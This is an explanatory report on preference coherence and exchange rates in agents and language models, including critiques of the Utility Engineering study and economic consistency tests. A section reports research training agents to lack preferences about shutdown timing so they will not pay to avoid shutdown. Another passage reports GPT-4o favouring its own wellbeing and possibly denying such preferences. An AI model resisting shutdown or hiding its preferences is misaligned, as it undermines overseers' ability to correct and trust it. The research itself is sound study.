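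Fitting a logit model to the second pattern would give an exchange rate of about 12.5 and a lot of noise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar point about the comparisons people use to train AI systems. These generally don't let people answer that two options are incomparable, and forcing an answer can make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

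Gaps in an agent's preferences can also look like context effects. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports an argument by Eliaz and Ok that incomplete preferences are consistent with preference reversals. The wording of a question might decide a choice that the agent's preferences leave open. But if gaps explain the effect, wording should matter only inside them. Suppose a creature has no settled preference between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15. If rewording the question makes it trade 30 blue balls for a red one, the gap can't explain that.

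Adding a "can't say" option to a forced choice helps only partly. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four language models a ranking of single items and asked them to compare bundles. If someone ranks a first, then b, c and d, we can't tell whether they would prefer a and d together or b and c together. The models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle had 20, and they seldom stated that this was an assumption. The models were judging someone else's preferences, but an observer who saw only the answers would infer a strict priority order where there was only missing information. Adding a "not enough information" option made the models report this more often on some tasks, but on one task it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option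 when there was enough information to answer.

### Agents trained to have gaps

Engineers can create preferential gaps deliberately. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run, in the hope that more capable agents trained this way wouldn't resist shutdown. The agents collect coins in a grid, and pressing a button gives them more time. Each agent plays many rounds in the same grid and can't remember earlier rounds. The reward for a coin of value c is

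λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the round number, n is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is below 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first round's length in the second round multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05.

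The best policy is to choose the length of the run at random and then collect as much as possible. Because the reward is divided by m, choosing at random is still best when the longer run offers a more valuable coin.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether this carries over to new situations. They scored how random the choice between two lengths was, from 0 to 1. Agents trained with two deep reinforcement learning methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 in grids they had never seen. An agent that picked one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75. A language model scored 0.96 on written versions of the task, which is equivalent to picking one length about 62% of the time.

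An agent with no preference about when it shuts down shouldn't pay to change the time. A later post on the study, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, describes a test of this in a setting unlike the training tasks. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model, so the lack of preference carried over only partly to the new setting.

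Whether these agents have a utility function depends on how much of their behavior we count as one choice. An ideally trained agent has incomplete preferences within a round, so no utility function over coins and run lengths fits them. But its policy maximizes a single expected reward over the whole series of rounds.

### Inferring a priority order

A single choice often can't distinguish a strict priority order from a large weight, and sometimes no number of choices can. Suppose a robot always puts safety before speed, its safety scores are whole numbers, and its speed scores run from 0 to 100. A weighted sum with a weight of 101 on safety and 1 on speed would produce the same choices. The two models would differ only if the robot could gain much more speed for a tiny loss of safety. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) points out that strict priorities are unreasonable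 mainly because they rule out such trades, and that many real decisions don't involve such trades.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, use a softer version in which small differences don't count. Their method, LORI, learns several reward functions and their order of priority from pairwise choices. For each reward function r, the probability that x is significantly better than y is

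1 / (1 + exp(−α(r(x) − r(y) − ε)))

A difference larger than the threshold ε is more likely than not to count as significant, and α controls the noise. If neither option is significantly better on the top reward function, the agent compares them on the next one. With one reward function and a threshold of zero, this is the ordinary logit rule.

Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts wanted an average white blood cell count of at least five and, once that was achieved, the smallest possible tumor. LORI and a method that fits a single weighted sum each learned from 1,000 comparisons and then predicted 1,000 new ones:

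| True preferences | LORI | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count first, then tumor size | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| One weighted sum | 96.9% | 97.0% |

LORI therefore did better than the weighted sum when the priorities were real, and almost as well when they weren't. Some of its advantage may come from having reward functions that could level off, as the experts' interest in blood count did above five, which the weighted sum couldn't do. A single nonlinear function that levels off at five might have predicted the choices just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

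Hüyük and colleagues also applied both methods to 2.45 million comparisons implied by liver transplant decisions in the US. Need was how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and benefit was how much longer the patient would live with one. In the weighted sum, one day of need was worth 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. With LORI, need came first, with a threshold of about 65 days. If the other patient would benefit far more, the fitted LORI model gives the needier patient a just over 50% chance of getting the organ when the difference in need is 65 days, and about 87% when it is 200 days. This contradicts Hüyük and colleagues' statement that a difference above the threshold guarantees the needier patient the organ. The priority on need matches US practice, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and lets clinicians decline the offers.

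Thresholds have a surprising consequence. Suppose the delivery robot puts safety first but ignores differences in collision risk below one percentage point, and then prefers the shorter route:

| Route | Collision risk | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 30 meters |
| B | 0.6% | 20 meters |
| C | 1.2% | 10 meters |

Suppose a robot takes the shorter of two routes unless the difference in risk exceeds a fixed threshold, in which case it takes the safer one. Route B is shorter than A and slightly riskier, and C is shorter than B and slightly riskier, so the robot prefers B to A and C to B. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between those two exceeds the threshold. No utility function over risk and length fits this cycle, even though the robot follows one fixed rule and always makes the same choice between any two routes. So even proving that an agent has no utility function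 wouldn't show that its tradeoffs depend on context.

Priorities can also depend on context in a predictable way. In another simulation, Hüyük and colleagues had the priority between shrinking the tumor and limiting side effects switch at a patient age of around 40, and used LORI to estimate the age at which it switched. If we count the patient's age as part of the outcome, this is again a fixed rule.

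The results of all these comparisons can depend on which choices the observer holds out. If an agent has the utility function 3 ln x + ln y, a model with constant weights fitted near (10, 10) will predict other choices near (10, 10) well but fail at (30, 10). The observer needs to test rival models where their predictions differ, which usually means using new amounts, menus or contexts rather than a random sample of the old ones.

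### Will agents become coherent?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that advanced agents will end up maximizing expected utility whatever they start with. They argue that any other agent will sometimes accept a dominated outcome, and that capable agents will avoid this. For example, the person who paid three cents in swaps and ended up with the same apple accepted a dominated outcome.

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step of this argument. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows which axioms are equivalent to maximizing expected utility, but it isn't about dominated outcomes. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose.

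In the money pump argument for completeness, you start with the egg and a dollar. You have no preference between them and the album, so you might swap. You also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so you might swap again and lose a dollar for nothing. But your preferences never required either swap, and Thornley suggests a rule that prevents the loss, which is never to choose anything worse than an option you turned down earlier. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than what you gave up. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices, this rule never makes it act against a preference.

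The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives a money pump for each axiom, assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. Thornley's rule violates this because it takes into account the egg and the dollar, which are already gone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule gives a strong reason to doubt Gustafsson's assumption. The rule also makes the agent's choice between the same two options depend on its history. An agent that starts with the album may swap it for the egg half the time, while one that gave up the egg and a dollar for the album will always keep it. An observer can therefore again mistake incomplete preferences for context-dependent weights. Starting each test from a fresh state avoids this.

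Grace defends a weaker claim, that incoherence creates incentives to become more coherent. An agent may notice that it is wasting money and change its own preferences, its designers may change them, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. The creature that trades between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one would probably settle on a figure such as 12. But a creature that always values red balls at 15 on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is already consistent, so it has no reason of its own to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it if it pays $15 on a Tuesday for a ball the owner wouldn't buy at $13.

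Grace doesn't know how strong these incentives are, and notes that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody can yet say what it means for a real agent to have preferences apart from its behavior. Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points, which are related to health but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Rohin Shah agreed that an agent with goals that are already present but weak has a reason to pursue them more consistently, but did not accept that intelligence alone gives an agent goals.

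Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out fully consistent choices in a reasonable amount of time.

Developers may, however, have a reason to train gaps away. Thorstad argues that training agents to have gaps greatly reduces their performance. Cullen and colleagues found instead that their deep reinforcement learning agents with gaps were 11% and 18% more useful than ordinary ones in new grids. But they measured usefulness as the share of coins available for the run length the agent chose, which leaves out any loss from choosing a run length with less to collect. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an agent that picks between them at random collects 3 on average, while one that prefers the long run collects 4. Developers who cared only about total coin value would prefer the second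 agent, which has no gap.

If Grace is right, the pressure toward coherence should be strongest on tradeoffs where inconsistency reduces reward during training, and weak or absent on tradeoffs that never come up in training. An agent could then have a precise exchange rate between speed and energy use, which it trades off constantly, and a wide gap between two outcomes it has only read about.

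## What exchange rates do forced choices imply for language models?

Forced choices imply very unequal exchange rates for some language models, but the rates depend heavily on the question's wording. In the best-known example, GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. A critic who reran the experiment got about six, then 1.7 after rewording the question to spell out who would die. Models learn about such outcomes only from text, so there was never much reason to expect precise exchange rates between them.

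### From 500 outcomes to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, called them observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. The procedure was as follows:

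1. Ask about a random selection of pairs, in both orders, usually repeating each question ten times.
2. Fit a Thurstone model to the answers.
3. Ask about new pairs whose fitted utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far, then go back to step 2.

The Thurstone model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

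P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. Mantas Mazeika, the study's first author, later said that the team compared 2n log n pairs for n outcomes, which is about 6,200 here.

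In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that flips a coin for each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately than the smaller models'. This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes fairly consistently under one wording, though other axioms have to be tested separately. But many of the triples must have been easy to rank. Any model that can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones will rank $500,000, a kayak and an asteroid impact without a cycle. A cycle test also checks only the ranking, while an exchange rate depends on the distances between utilities.

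### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X," such as a number of people from one country saved from terminal illness. They estimated the utility of each outcome as before, then fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, and the slope a shows how much utility rises as the number grows. To find how many units of Y are as good as N units of X, we set the two curves equal and solve for M, the number of units of Y:

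a_Y ln M + b_Y = a_X ln N + b_X

M = N^(a_X/a_Y) × exp((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y)

If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate M/N is exp((b_X − b_Y)/a), whatever the quantity. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the quantity. For example, suppose saving N people from country X has a utility of 0.6 ln N + 1, and saving N people from country Y has a utility of 0.4 ln N + 1:

| People saved from X | Equally good number from Y | Y lives per X life |
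|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

This model's exchange rate between the two countries' lives is one to one or ten to one, depending on how many lives are at stake. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one rate for each pair of goods. Olli Järviniemi, one of the study's critics, couldn't work out what kind of averaging this involves.

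A small slope is a bigger problem, because it turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. Suppose the slopes are equal, and saving people from X has a utility 0.23 higher than saving the same number from Y. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks X only 59% of the time. Yet the exchange rate could be almost anything:

| Slope | Y lives per X life |
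|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |

With a slope of 0.1, a model's choices barely depend on the number of people saved. Choosing between saving ten people and saving one person from the same country, it picks the ten only 59% of the time. With a slope of 1, a model would have to favor X 99% of the time at equal numbers to have an exchange rate of ten to one. So a rate of ten to one can come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak preference combined with a low slope.

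Estimation errors grow in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues excluded goods whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, or a typical error of 0.22 in utility. With a slope of 0.1, an error of that size in a curve's height would change the exchange rate by a factor of nine. The actual error in height should be smaller, since each curve averages over several quantities.

The rate also differs from the exchange rates earlier in this report, which described small trades. When two curves have the same slope, one more survivor adds about a/N to the utility of either group. If total utility is the sum of the two groups' utilities, a model with a rate of ten to one that had already saved 100 people from each country would be indifferent about which country the next survivor came from.

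### What GPT-4o's answers implied

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. According to a November 2025 article in the online magazine Pirate Wires, the same results imply that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. In a separate experiment on years of healthy life, GPT-4o placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

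They did check whether superficial changes affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, replaced the labels A and B, rephrased the questions, and placed them after long records of software engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions.

But exchange rates can change a lot even when two versions of the question give highly correlated utilities. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 in each version and a correlation of 0.98. A typical outcome's utility then differs by 0.2 between the versions. If one good's whole curve moved by that much, and its slope was 0.1, the good's exchange rates would change by a factor of seven.

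### Which question did the models answer?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran parts of the study using its published code and argued that the models often misunderstood the question. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the answers as choices between saving one group and saving another, but a model could also interpret the question as asking which of two pieces of news it would rather hear.

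In one test, GPT-4o mini was asked whether it would prefer that one Muslim person be saved from terminal illness or that it receive $30. When the money was option B, the model picked it 68% of the time. When nostalgebraist asked for an explanation, the model wrote that the money would benefit it directly, and gave no sign of thinking that the person would die as a result. The choice is easier to defend if the options are read as news, because people recover from serious illnesses every day, while strangers rarely hand out $30.

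nostalgebraist then rewrote the options to say what happens to both groups. The original question might offer a choice between 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims saved. In the new version, either 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, or the reverse. If the models had understood the original question as Mazeika and colleagues did, the change should have made no difference. These are nostalgebraist's results for GPT-4o:

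| Exchange rate | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 12 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o ranked these groups in the same order both times, but the differences between them were much smaller with the new wording. In the $30 test, GPT-4o mini now chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time.

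Under the formula for the exchange rate, the rewording could have caused the change in two ways. It may have reduced GPT-4o's preference for some countries over others, or it may have made the model's choices depend more on numbers. If the slopes became 3.4 times as steep and nothing else changed, the Japanese–American rate would fall from 6.2 to 1.7. We can't tell which happened from the exchange rates alone.

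Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately asked the models to judge each outcome against an assumed baseline, and had not meant the options to be mutually exclusive. An option that also says the other group dies describes a different state of the world, so its utility can differ. nostalgebraist objected that a preference about news isn't necessarily a bias. Hearing that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad news, because it suggests that malaria is spreading in the United States. A model could therefore prefer to hear about a Nigerian's recovery while valuing both lives equally. Mazeika thought this didn't apply to the experiment, which asked about terminal illnesses, because people everywhere get those.

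Mazeika also argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" in the questions already made it clear that only one group would survive. But nostalgebraist pointed out that the published code seemed to produce the chart of countries from a version of the questions without this phrase.

Mazeika did agree that the models don't have a single utility function, which is the point that matters most for whether they have stable tradeoffs. Mazeika also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, in results the team planned to add to the paper. On this view, how good an outcome seems to a model depends on how much computation it can use to think about it.

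### Averaging over position bias

The order of the options can matter more than their content. In the $30 test with the original wording, GPT-4o mini saved the person 32% of the time in one order and 99.999% of the time in the other. (Mazeika tried the same question and found that the model nearly always saved the person. nostalgebraist then got different probabilities on different attempts.)

Mazeika and colleagues handle the effect of option order by averaging over both orders. They argue that always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. For example, GPT-4o picks A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it always picks the money at $10,000 and always picks the car at $1,000. Averaging also makes the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. nostalgebraist had suggested estimating the effect of position separately, but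 found the argument about indifference convincing.

But the car example also fits a preferential gap, because the amounts were so far apart. If GPT-4o still picked A in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, it would be more likely to have a range of acceptable exchange rates than a single one.

Averaging can also distort the distances between utilities. Suppose a model follows the logit rule, and being listed first is worth 4 units of noise. If one option is better by 2 units, the model picks it 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 56%, which implies a difference of only 0.23 units. A true difference of 5 units would appear as 1.9. The second difference is 2.5 times as large as the first, but after averaging it appears eight times as large. Exchange rates depend on ratios of utility differences, so a strong position bias can change them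 even when both orders appear equally often. Estimating position as a separate term in the statistical model avoids this.

nostalgebraist also noticed that the fitted utility of $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of $800,000, and suggested building the logarithmic curve into the first stage of estimation. Mazeika answered that estimating each utility separately lets researchers check whether the curve fits, and that such errors mostly disappear when the model compares every pair.

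### From fitted curves to willingness to trade

Järviniemi objected mainly to the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" lives. Someone who heard this might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing nine Americans to save one Japanese person in a war, to count Japanese lives ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or to accept a much higher risk of fatal accidents in a company with American workers. Researchers could test these predictions by putting the model in simulated situations and varying people's nationalities. Järviniemi thought the study provided very little evidence about how the model would act in them. A person who had to answer one of the study's questions might reject its premise but pick an option anyway, and the answer would have little to do with how they would act.

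Mazeika replied that forced choices are common in behavioral economics, and that preferences about hypothetical situations matter too. If someone says they hate people from a certain country, we would worry even without evidence that they would hurt anyone.

The study also included open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. nostalgebraist objected that the question is obviously hypothetical. The result still shows that two ways of asking about preferences often agree, but it doesn't show whether the utilities affect what a model does, such as how hard it works.

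### The same method on newer models

In October 2025, the Pirate Wires author reran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models. The rerun kept the outcomes about terminal illness and used a similar estimation method, but changed most of the groups.

GPT-5's answers implied nearly equal values for the lives of all racial groups except white people, whose lives were worth about a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers implied that a white life was worth an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian life. Only Grok 4 Fast's answers implied about equal values for people of different races and sexes.

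GPT-4o was therefore not the only model with large inequalities. But the rerun didn't use nostalgebraist's rewording, so models treating the options as news could have inflated these rates too.

The names of the groups also mattered. GPT-5's choices gave undocumented immigrants about the same weight as legal immigrants and roughly 11 times the weight of "illegal aliens," even though "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" refer to essentially the same people. An exchange rate between groups can therefore partly reflect how positive or negative their names sound.

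The most extreme rate came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers implied that one undocumented immigrant was worth about 7,000 immigration enforcement agents. With a slope of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 for the noise, a model would have the same exchange rate if it picked the immigrants only 81% of the time at equal numbers.

### What models will pay for a hotel room

Willingness to pay is an exchange rate between money and something else. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated it by having three models choose hotel rooms for a user. They used the same 240 pairs of rooms throughout and set the models to always give their most likely answer. The rooms varied in price and six other attributes, such as the view and whether guests could cancel.

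They fitted a logit model to the choices and divided each attribute's coefficient by the one for price. The logit model also had a separate term for position, so it didn't rely on averaging. They then swapped options A and B in every pair and repeated the experiment. The table gives the results in Hong Kong dollars, with the original order first and the swapped order second. The last column comes from a 2015 study of people's choices by Masiero and colleagues:

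| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 721 / 810 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 378 / 377 | 122 |
| Harbor view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 241 / 381 | 771 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 12 / 160 | 164 |

Changing the order hardly affected GPT-4o's figures for the club, cancellation and the smartphone. Its figure for the view tripled, but the first estimate wasn't statistically significant, so some of the change may be noise. All three models' choices implied a much higher price for the club than people's choices did, and a lower price for the view. Smaller models often picked the first option whatever it was, or chose as if higher prices were better, so Reusens and colleagues left them out.

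The club's description was the longest in the question and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed these details, Llama's willingness to pay for the club fell from 1,874 to 864 dollars. Part of this drop could be reasonable, since a club known to serve breakfast is worth more than one that might not. Changing the currency to US dollars had less effect overall, although in one run Llama seemed to prefer lower floors.

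Information about the user had a far larger effect. GPT-4o would pay 160 dollars for the club when the user was a student on a tight budget, and 12,730 dollars when the user was a business traveler whose company covered everything. Human leisure travelers would pay 411 dollars and human business travelers 513. A good assistant should make different tradeoffs for different users, so GPT-4o's behavior isn't inconsistent, but it greatly exaggerated the difference seen in people. Gemini went further and always picked the cheaper room for the student, which looks like a strict priority on price and made willingness to pay impossible to estimate.

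The models' willingness to pay also depended on examples of the user's past choices. After seeing the user take the more expensive room three times, the models would pay 6 to 10 times as much for the club as they would with no information. Their overall willingness to pay was closest to people's after they saw the user take the cheaper room three times.

The largest figures shouldn't be taken literally. Prices ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 dollars, so no two rooms differed by more than 1,600 dollars. A willingness to pay of 12,730 dollars means that price barely affected the choice, since dividing by a price coefficient close to zero gives a huge number. Small slopes inflate the exchange rates between lives for the same reason.

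### Income against length of life

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's tradeoffs with people's on the same choices. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans pairs of life stories, several paragraphs long, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates in which the researchers randomly varied income, age at death and a few other details. They used the same version of GPT-5.4 for every query and told it to answer as an adult American. The results therefore measure how well the model can stand in for Americans, and may be weak evidence of the tradeoffs it would make in another role.

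GPT-5.4's immediate answers matched a random person's choice about 66% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 61% of the time. The model was also more consistent than people, giving the same answer to a repeated question 92% of the time, compared with 74% for people.

To estimate the tradeoffs, Abdel Haq and colleagues measured how strongly choices responded to the logarithms of income and age at death. They then divided the second effect by the first. They did the same for a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours. Here is how much weight GPT-5.4 gave each attribute relative to income, compared with people:

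| Attribute | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 45% more | 127% more |
| Hardship at work | 31% less | 75% more |

For the immediate answers, neither difference from people was statistically significant. After reasoning, the difference for length of life was.

With reasoning, GPT-5.4's choices predicted people's choices slightly better, but its tradeoffs moved further from theirs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help the model notice the most important features of a story, while tradeoffs between income and length of life may depend more on intuition.

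When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its position bias ran in the opposite direction to people's and was about five times as strong. After reasoning, its bias ran in the same direction as people's. The researchers estimated the effect of position separately, so the reversal doesn't explain the change in tradeoffs. The weight on length of life relative to income was more than 50% higher when the model reasoned first, even though the stories, the model and its instructions about whom to represent were the same in both conditions.

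## Do language models pass economists' tests of consistent choice?

Language models pass most of these tests, often with higher scores than people. They do worse when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the options. Such a change rarely affects which of two clearly different options a model picks, but it does affect how strongly the model prefers that option, which is enough to shift an exchange rate.

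### Budget experiments

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. They scored each set of 25 choices with Afriat's efficiency index, on which 1 means that the choices fit a single utility function, and ran each set 100 times. They also gave the tasks to 347 Americans. These are the average scores:

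| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But GPT-3.5's consistency scores dropped when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though every budget stayed the same. The scores also dropped when the model had to pick from a list of 11 options. People's scores fell too, but by less.

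Chen and colleagues also estimated what GPT-3.5 preferred, by fitting the utility function

w·x^ρ + (1 − w)·y^ρ

People gave their own payment a weight w of 0.735 and the stranger's a weight of 0.265. GPT-3.5 gave its own payment a weight of 0.512, but this may not reflect generosity, because its w was between 0.50 and 0.51 for all four pairs of goods, and its ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52.

GPT-3.5 would produce almost exactly these estimates if it simply split its points in proportion to the two numbers in the question. For example, if a point bought three units of meat or one of tomatoes, it would spend 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. An agent with w and ρ both equal to 0.5 would make the same choices. GPT-3.5's high scores may therefore reflect a consistent way of handling numbers rather than a preference between meat and tomatoes.

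Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of the tasks with two large models and two small ones. The models answered either one question at a time or all 25 in a single reply:

| Model | Risk, one at a time | Sharing, one at a time | Risk, all at once | Sharing, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
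| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.739 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.756 |

In comparable experiments, people averaged between 0.881 and 0.980 for risk and between 0.860 and 0.967 for sharing. When answering one question at a time, all four models scored significantly higher than random choosers. A list of options still lowered the small models' scores, to between 0.85 and 0.94, but it hardly affected GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

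Even when the models answered one question at a time, they had access to their earlier answers, so they could stay consistent by following those answers. Wang and colleagues also scored each set of 25 choices separately, so a model could favor itself in one set and the stranger in the next and still score 1 on both.

Adding goods without adding budgets makes GARP easier to pass. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions and for a fixed number of budgets, a random chooser's probability of violating GARP falls exponentially as the number of goods grows. With many goods, the cost of a random bundle at another set of prices stays close to its average. For any two budgets, these average costs, as fractions of the budget at those prices, multiply to at least 1. The two bundles therefore can't both cost less than the budget at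 each other's prices, as a violation between them would require. Andrews suggests that GARP may be more demanding in richer settings than two goods and a few budgets, but a test with more goods also needs more budgets.

### Reading utilities from a model's scores

A budget test shows only whether some utility function fits the choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated the function itself. They asked 12 models to choose between two portfolios at a time, each described by its expected annual return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). The models had to answer immediately with a single letter.

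A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write. The probability that it writes token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the token's score, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. This is the logit choice rule, with the score as the utility and the temperature as the noise level.

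We can derive the formula from a random utility model. Add τε to each score, where ε is a separate random number for each token, and pick the token with the highest total. Let each ε follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives a probability of exp(−e^(−z)) that ε is below z. If token i's own random number is ε, another token j falls short of it with probability

exp(−e^(−ε) · e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ))

Multiplying these probabilities over all the other tokens and then averaging over ε gives 1/K, where K is the sum of e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over all tokens j, including i. 1/K equals P(i).

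The result holds for any token in any text, so it can't show that the scores are utilities. A model choosing between "cat" and "dog" as the next word of a story also follows the logit rule. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that how the models work doesn't guarantee stable preferences, and they test for such preferences separately.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and read the scores it gives each option. A single run gives the exact gap between two options' scores, even when the model picks one option so often that its choices alone would give a poor estimate of the gap.

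To turn scores into an exchange rate, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

The expected return μ and the standard deviation σ are both in percent. The coefficient β measures risk aversion. It is the number of percentage points of return that a model would give up to reduce R by 1. If the scores equal κV plus a constant, the gap between the two options' scores is

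u_A − u_B = α + κ(μ_A − μ_B) − κβ(R_A − R_B)

where α is the advantage of the first position. A linear regression gives κ and κβ, and dividing the second by the first gives β.

Buchanan and Foster removed α by showing each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two gaps. Unlike averaging choice rates, this doesn't distort the distances between utilities if the first position adds the same amount in both orders. Five of the models were proprietary, so they asked those models each question 20 times and fitted a logit model to the answers.

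All 12 models were risk averse, but to very different degrees. Estimates of β ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. Qwen would accept a standard deviation of 30% instead if the expected return rose to about 7.5%, while Ministral would require about 17%.

Buchanan and Foster chose most of their pairs to have large and varied differences. On those pairs, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps. On randomly drawn pairs, it explained only 48% to 71%. The estimates of β from the random pairs differed by 12% or less, but the estimates of κ were 7% to 47% higher. These results suggest that a unit of utility doesn't always change the scores by the same amount, although the method assumes it does.

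### Six tests of the models' preferences

Buchanan and Foster ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters. It was at least 0.96 except for Llama 3.1 8B (0.90) and 70B (0.76).
- Monotonicity is how often the model favors a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Every model scored 1.
- Continuity checks whether a model that prefers one portfolio to a reference and the reference to another will switch somewhere as the better portfolio gradually turns into the worse one. Every model scored 1.
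- Transitivity checks whether a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Reflexivity checks whether the model is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios.
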